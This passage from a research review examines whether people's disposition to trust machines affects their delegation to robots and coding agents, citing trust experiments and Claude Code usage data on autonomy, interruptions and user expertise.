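Chung and Yang sorted people into types by their trust ratings alone, but the types also differed in behaviour, which the sorting didn't guarantee. Disbelievers were less than half as likely as Bayesian decision makers to follow the detector without checking, and their total score was 11% lower.

Disbelievers scored lower because their joystick performance suffered while they were looking at photographs. They did slightly better at detecting people, though not significantly. The joystick task earned twice as many points as detection. If the detection difference is real, detection would have to be worth more than nine times as much for disbelievers to come out ahead. That weighting would be hard to justify in a game, but it might be about right in a search for armed people.

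Checking was also a sensible response to the detector. In the group with the least reliable detector, 36 of the 44 alarms were false. Low trust in that group could reflect good judgment, so the lower score is weak evidence that a wary disposition hurts performance. The disbelievers also ended the experiment more confident in their own performance than the Bayesian decision makers were, which may be another reason they did more of the checking themselves.

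Biswas and colleagues come closer to testing whether disposition itself changes delegation. People in their study delegated mainly according to what they believed about the AI, and a belief 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 19%. With belief held constant, each extra point of propensity raised the odds by 34%, as much as 17 extra points of belief would. Someone who would otherwise delegate half the time would delegate 57% of the time with one more point of propensity.

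This matches what Colquitt, Scott and LePine found for trust between people, but the result is uncertain. The 34% could be as low as 1% or as high as 78%. People's estimates of the AI's accuracy are a rough measure of what they believe, so propensity may partly reflect beliefs that the estimates missed. The analysis also left out self-confidence. In a separate analysis of the same data, more self-confident people delegated less when belief was held constant. If people who trust machines are less self-confident, some of the apparent effect of propensity may be due to their lower self-confidence.

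Biswas and colleagues also pooled all ten trials of each task and assumed that propensity had the same effect throughout. Propensity might instead affect the first few choices strongly and the last few hardly at all.

### Trust that doesn't lead to delegation

Several experiments have found that people's dispositions affect how much they trust a machine but not how much they use it. Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025), in *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, suggest one reason: only some kinds of trust lead to delegation.

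In one study, 373 Italians used a web page to tell NAO, a small humanoid robot, how to build a tower from four blocks, and watched videos of it carrying out their instructions. Depending on the group, NAO succeeded or failed, did only what it was told or also did the next step unasked, and was cheerful or grumpy. Participants then rated their cognitive trust (whether the robot is capable and follows instructions) and their affective trust (whether it is friendly and pleasant). They also chose, on a five-level scale, how much they would leave to the robot when building another tower.

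People with more positive attitudes towards robots reported more cognitive and affective trust, and attitude had a larger effect on affective trust. But attitude had no significant effect on how much they would delegate to the robot. Of the two kinds of trust, only cognitive trust predicted delegation. Asking operators whether a robot is friendly would therefore measure their attitudes and the robot's manners, but wouldn't help predict what they will delegate.

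Attitude may still have a small effect on delegation, despite the null result. Each extra point of attitude, on a scale from 1 to 6, went with 0.33 more points of cognitive trust, and each point of cognitive trust went with 0.35 more levels of delegation. Multiplying the two gives about 0.11 levels per point of attitude, an effect the study could easily have missed. Participants delegated 1.27 levels more to a competent robot than to an incompetent one.

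In this experiment, people's willingness to delegate depended far more on the robot than on their attitude to robots. However, the robot's competence was extreme, since it either built the tower or failed, and participants did not bear the consequences of delegating. Cantucci and colleagues also measured attitudes after people had watched the robot, so seeing it fail may have made some people more negative about robots.

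They also found that the gap in delegation between the competent and incompetent robots was about 1.7 levels when the robots had acted on their own initiative, and about 0.9 levels when they had only followed instructions. This pattern came mainly from the cheerful robot, so it may not generalize. But it makes sense that people learn more about a robot's competence when it makes some of its own decisions, and so learn less when low trust keeps it from doing so.

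Chiou and colleagues' experiment with a simulated rescue robot also linked a trait (locus of control) to trust but not to time in autonomous mode. The trait wasn't significantly related to how often people switched modes, and trust in the robot wasn't significantly related to time in autonomous mode in either group.

Behaviour did correlate with how well people felt that they and the robot understood each other's intentions. When the robot could also switch modes itself, people who felt more of this mutual understanding switched less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). If this finding is right, a designer might gain more by making the robot's intentions clear than by measuring trust.

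This finding may not be right, because the researchers tested 36 correlations, comparing three attitudes with six outcomes in two groups. About two of those would be significant by chance, and three were. In groups this small, a correlation has to be around 0.65 to count as significant. Average trust was above 4 out of 5 in both groups, so there were few distrustful operators to learn from.

Overall, the evidence suggests that a person's disposition affects their trust more than their delegation. The best evidence that it affects delegation at all comes from Biswas and colleagues, who recorded thousands of real choices, whereas other studies asked hypothetical questions or had few participants. Their result could be right even though the smaller studies found no effect, because an effect of that size would be hard to detect with ten people.

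### Months of experience with coding agents

Each of these experiments took place in a single sitting. Longer records exist for coding agents, AI systems that read and edit files and run commands on a user's computer. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it act without asking. Users grant this autonomy directly, without a gate that estimates their trust.

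New users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The share rises gradually with experience. Anthropic's account, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), suggests that users steadily come to trust the agent more, but also that some may be changing a default setting to suit their preferences.

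Selection could also explain part of the rise. People who distrust the agent may give up after a few sessions, leaving experienced users who were more trusting from the start. To separate learning from selection, Anthropic would need to measure people's trust propensity at the beginning and follow the same people over time.

Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving every step and instead monitor the work, intervening when something looks wrong. A system that set autonomy by trust and treated every interruption as distrust would reduce the agent's autonomy for the users who had chosen to grant it the most.

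Knowledge of the task seems to matter as well as familiarity with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions and uses Claude, the underlying AI model, to rate each user's expertise in the task. An instruction from a novice led to about 5 actions by the agent, and one from an expert led to about 12.

Much of that gap comes from experts doing different work. After controlling for task type, task value, the user's occupation, the month and the model, the number of actions still rose by 9% with each of the four steps from novice to expert, or about 41% in total. Novices' sessions ended in verified success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher.

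This is the opposite of the driving example, where Jonas's skill was a reason to give the robot less to do. A coding agent's user mostly decides what to build and leaves the details to the agent, and a user who knows the subject can give instructions that let the agent work usefully for longer. So expertise can be a reason for more autonomy if the expert uses it to direct the machine, or for less if the expert uses it to do the machine's work.

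The coding data can't show which comes first, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A user may look more expert when a session goes smoothly. The number of actions per instruction depends on how the agent responds as well as on how much freedom the user meant to give it.

### Comparing operators under a working gate

None of these studies measured operators' trust propensity, had them work with the same robot whose autonomy depended on their trust, and compared how much autonomy it had with each operator. Li and Zhang's rescue game tied autonomy to trust, but its 16 students were too few to compare by propensity. The drone experiment came close to this design, but the drone used trust to decide what to recommend, and the human always made the final choice.

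A gate could make differences last longer than they did in these experiments, where people could keep watching the machine even if they distrusted it. A good test would randomly assign operators to two groups, one with a gate and one whose robot has the same fixed autonomy for everyone. If propensity stopped predicting trust after a few weeks in the second group but not in the first, the gate would be making the differences last longer. The test would need about 190 operators in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2 between propensity and trust.

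Researchers could answer part of the question with existing data. Chung and Yang collected a propensity score and 100 trust ratings from each of their 130 participants. Comparing how strongly propensity correlates with the first and hundredth ratings would show how much of its effect remained at the end of the session. Biswas and colleagues could similarly estimate how the effect of propensity on delegation changes from the first trial of a task to the tenth.
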